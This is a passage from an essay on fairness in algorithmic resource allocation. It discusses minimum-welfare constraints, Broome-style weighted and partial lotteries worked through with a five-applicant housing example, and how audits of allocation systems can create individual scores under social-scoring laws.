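Here wₙ is the original weight, and ηₙ is a multiplier that is zero unless the minimum is binding for that person. So a bound on harm creates a new implied valuation.

The five applicants for two flats, A to E, with benefits of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, show how large the change can be. Suppose everyone's original weight is 1 and the city gives each applicant a chance of a flat instead of a guaranteed place, with a minimum expected benefit of 1 each. E needs a 50% chance to reach the minimum, D 25%, C 17% and B 14%, which leaves A with 94%. The expected total falls from 16 to about 12.5.

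At this solution, a small increase in anyone's chance of a flat must add the same amount to the objective. A's benefit is 9 and E's is 2, so if A's weight is 1, E's must be 4.5. The weights for B, C and D are 1.29, 1.5 and 2.25. E gains least from a flat but has the highest weight, although the city published equal weights for all five.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested minimum welfare levels on data from 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Without a minimum, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. With a minimum, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare declined as the researchers raised it. The decline came from meeting the minimum for a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below it. Critics could reasonably ask why everyone else should give up so much for them. A minimum also doesn't stop a system from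 using unrelated data on people who are above it.

### Weighted lotteries

The philosopher John Broome defends lotteries in his 1990 essay *Fairness*. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies his theory to algorithms. A person has a *claim* to something if fairness is a reason to give it to them, for example because they need or deserve it. When an optimizer adds up benefits, a larger benefit to one person outweighs a smaller benefit to another. Broome argues that a claim still matters when someone else's is stronger. If two patients need one kidney and their claims are almost equal, it is unfair to give one of them no chance at all. A lottery gives the loser what Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction", and people with stronger claims should get better chances.

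Jain and colleagues propose drawing one person at a time, with each remaining person's chance proportional to the strength of their claim. The table compares this method with the others for the five applicants, using each applicant's benefit as the strength of their claim.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | Expected total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest benefits first | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.0 |
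| A flat for A, then a weighted lottery between B and C | 100% | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% | 15.5 |
| Weighted lottery for both flats | 59% | 50% | 44% | 31% | 16% | 13.0 |
| Minimum expected benefit of 1 | 94% | 14% | 17% | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Equal lottery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 11.2 |

The partial lottery in the second row responds to an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. In Jain and colleagues' version, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 1% chance. If the second patient wins a weighted lottery, that seems very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some of the resources to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only near the cut-off.

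One test of partial lotteries used Swiss unemployment records from 2003. Assistance was available for a quarter of the people, and the goal was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Drawing lots for half of the places, among people near the cut-off, made the selection only 0.8% less accurate. Another version drew lots where 11 retrained copies of a model disagreed about who should get a place. For one type of model, this randomized about a third of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for randomizing the same share near the cut-off. The losses are small because the predictions are too uncertain to rank similar people reliably.

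Lotteries also make it less likely that the same people lose everywhere. If three agencies each have two flats and rank the five applicants identically, D and E are certain to get no flat. If the agencies instead run independent weighted lotteries, D has a 33% chance of getting no flat and E has a 59% chance. This addresses part of Walzer's concern, since a low ranking no longer determines the result in every sphere.

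As a substitute for a ban on scoring, however, a weighted lottery has the drawback of needing an explicit score for the strength of each person's claim. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) discusses an objection by Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, who consider weighted lotteries unacceptable for indivisible goods. Part of the difficulty is measuring the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues reply that any method of allocation faces similar uncertainty. This defends weighted lotteries well against other ways of ranking people, but less well against an equal lottery, which needs only a rule about who may enter.

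Fairness in Broome's sense also cannot be the city's only aim. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness "has been perfectly achieved" if all candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. Leaving both flats empty would then be perfectly fair to applicants with equal claims. The reason to fill them is that people benefit, and a city that cares about that has to decide how much total benefit to give up for fairer chances.

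### Audits that create scores

Each of these rules needs some checking, and an audit can create the scores that a ban is meant to prevent. Suppose a city uses a network that has never stored a score. An auditor fits a behavioural valuation to its decisions, trains a probe on its activations and saves the results in a spreadsheet, with a number beside every applicant's name.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate how much each person's participation harms or benefits every other person, which gives an idea of how revealing such a table could be. For 2,387 people, that is about 5.7 million figures. People whose minimum-welfare constraint is binding stand out because everyone else would do better without them. The paper also describes a rule that caps the harm one person's participation can do to the rest and lowers the weight of anyone who would exceed the cap. So one agency could use the table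 to protect people who are doing badly, while another could use it to give less weight to people whose inclusion leaves others worse off.

The numbers may also be wrong. A model fitted to dispatch records rated Sam at four times Tess's strength because he parked closer to the station. If the auditor's file reached another company, that company might mistake Sam's number for a measure of how good a driver he is.

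An auditor's table is probably not social scoring under the EU ban as long as nobody uses it to decide how to treat people. The Texas law mentions an intent to calculate a valuation, which an auditor clearly has, but it also requires harm. The danger is that someone will later use the table to decide how to treat people, so the safeguards have to control where it goes. Following Nissenbaum's framework, the city could send the records only to the auditor, on condition that the auditor uses them only to test the system and then deletes them. Her original list does not include the recipient's purpose in using the information, but she writes that she is increasingly persuaded to add it.

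Auditors can often avoid naming anyone by testing a copy of the network on fictitious applicants, or by publishing one estimated weight for each large group, as Björkegren and colleagues did for PROGRESA. These methods can show that a system gives indigenous households less weight or uses bus records to allocate flats, but not why Ana was turned away. To explain that, the auditor would have to keep the means of calculating each person's value rather than a table of values, and calculate Ana's when she asks to see it.
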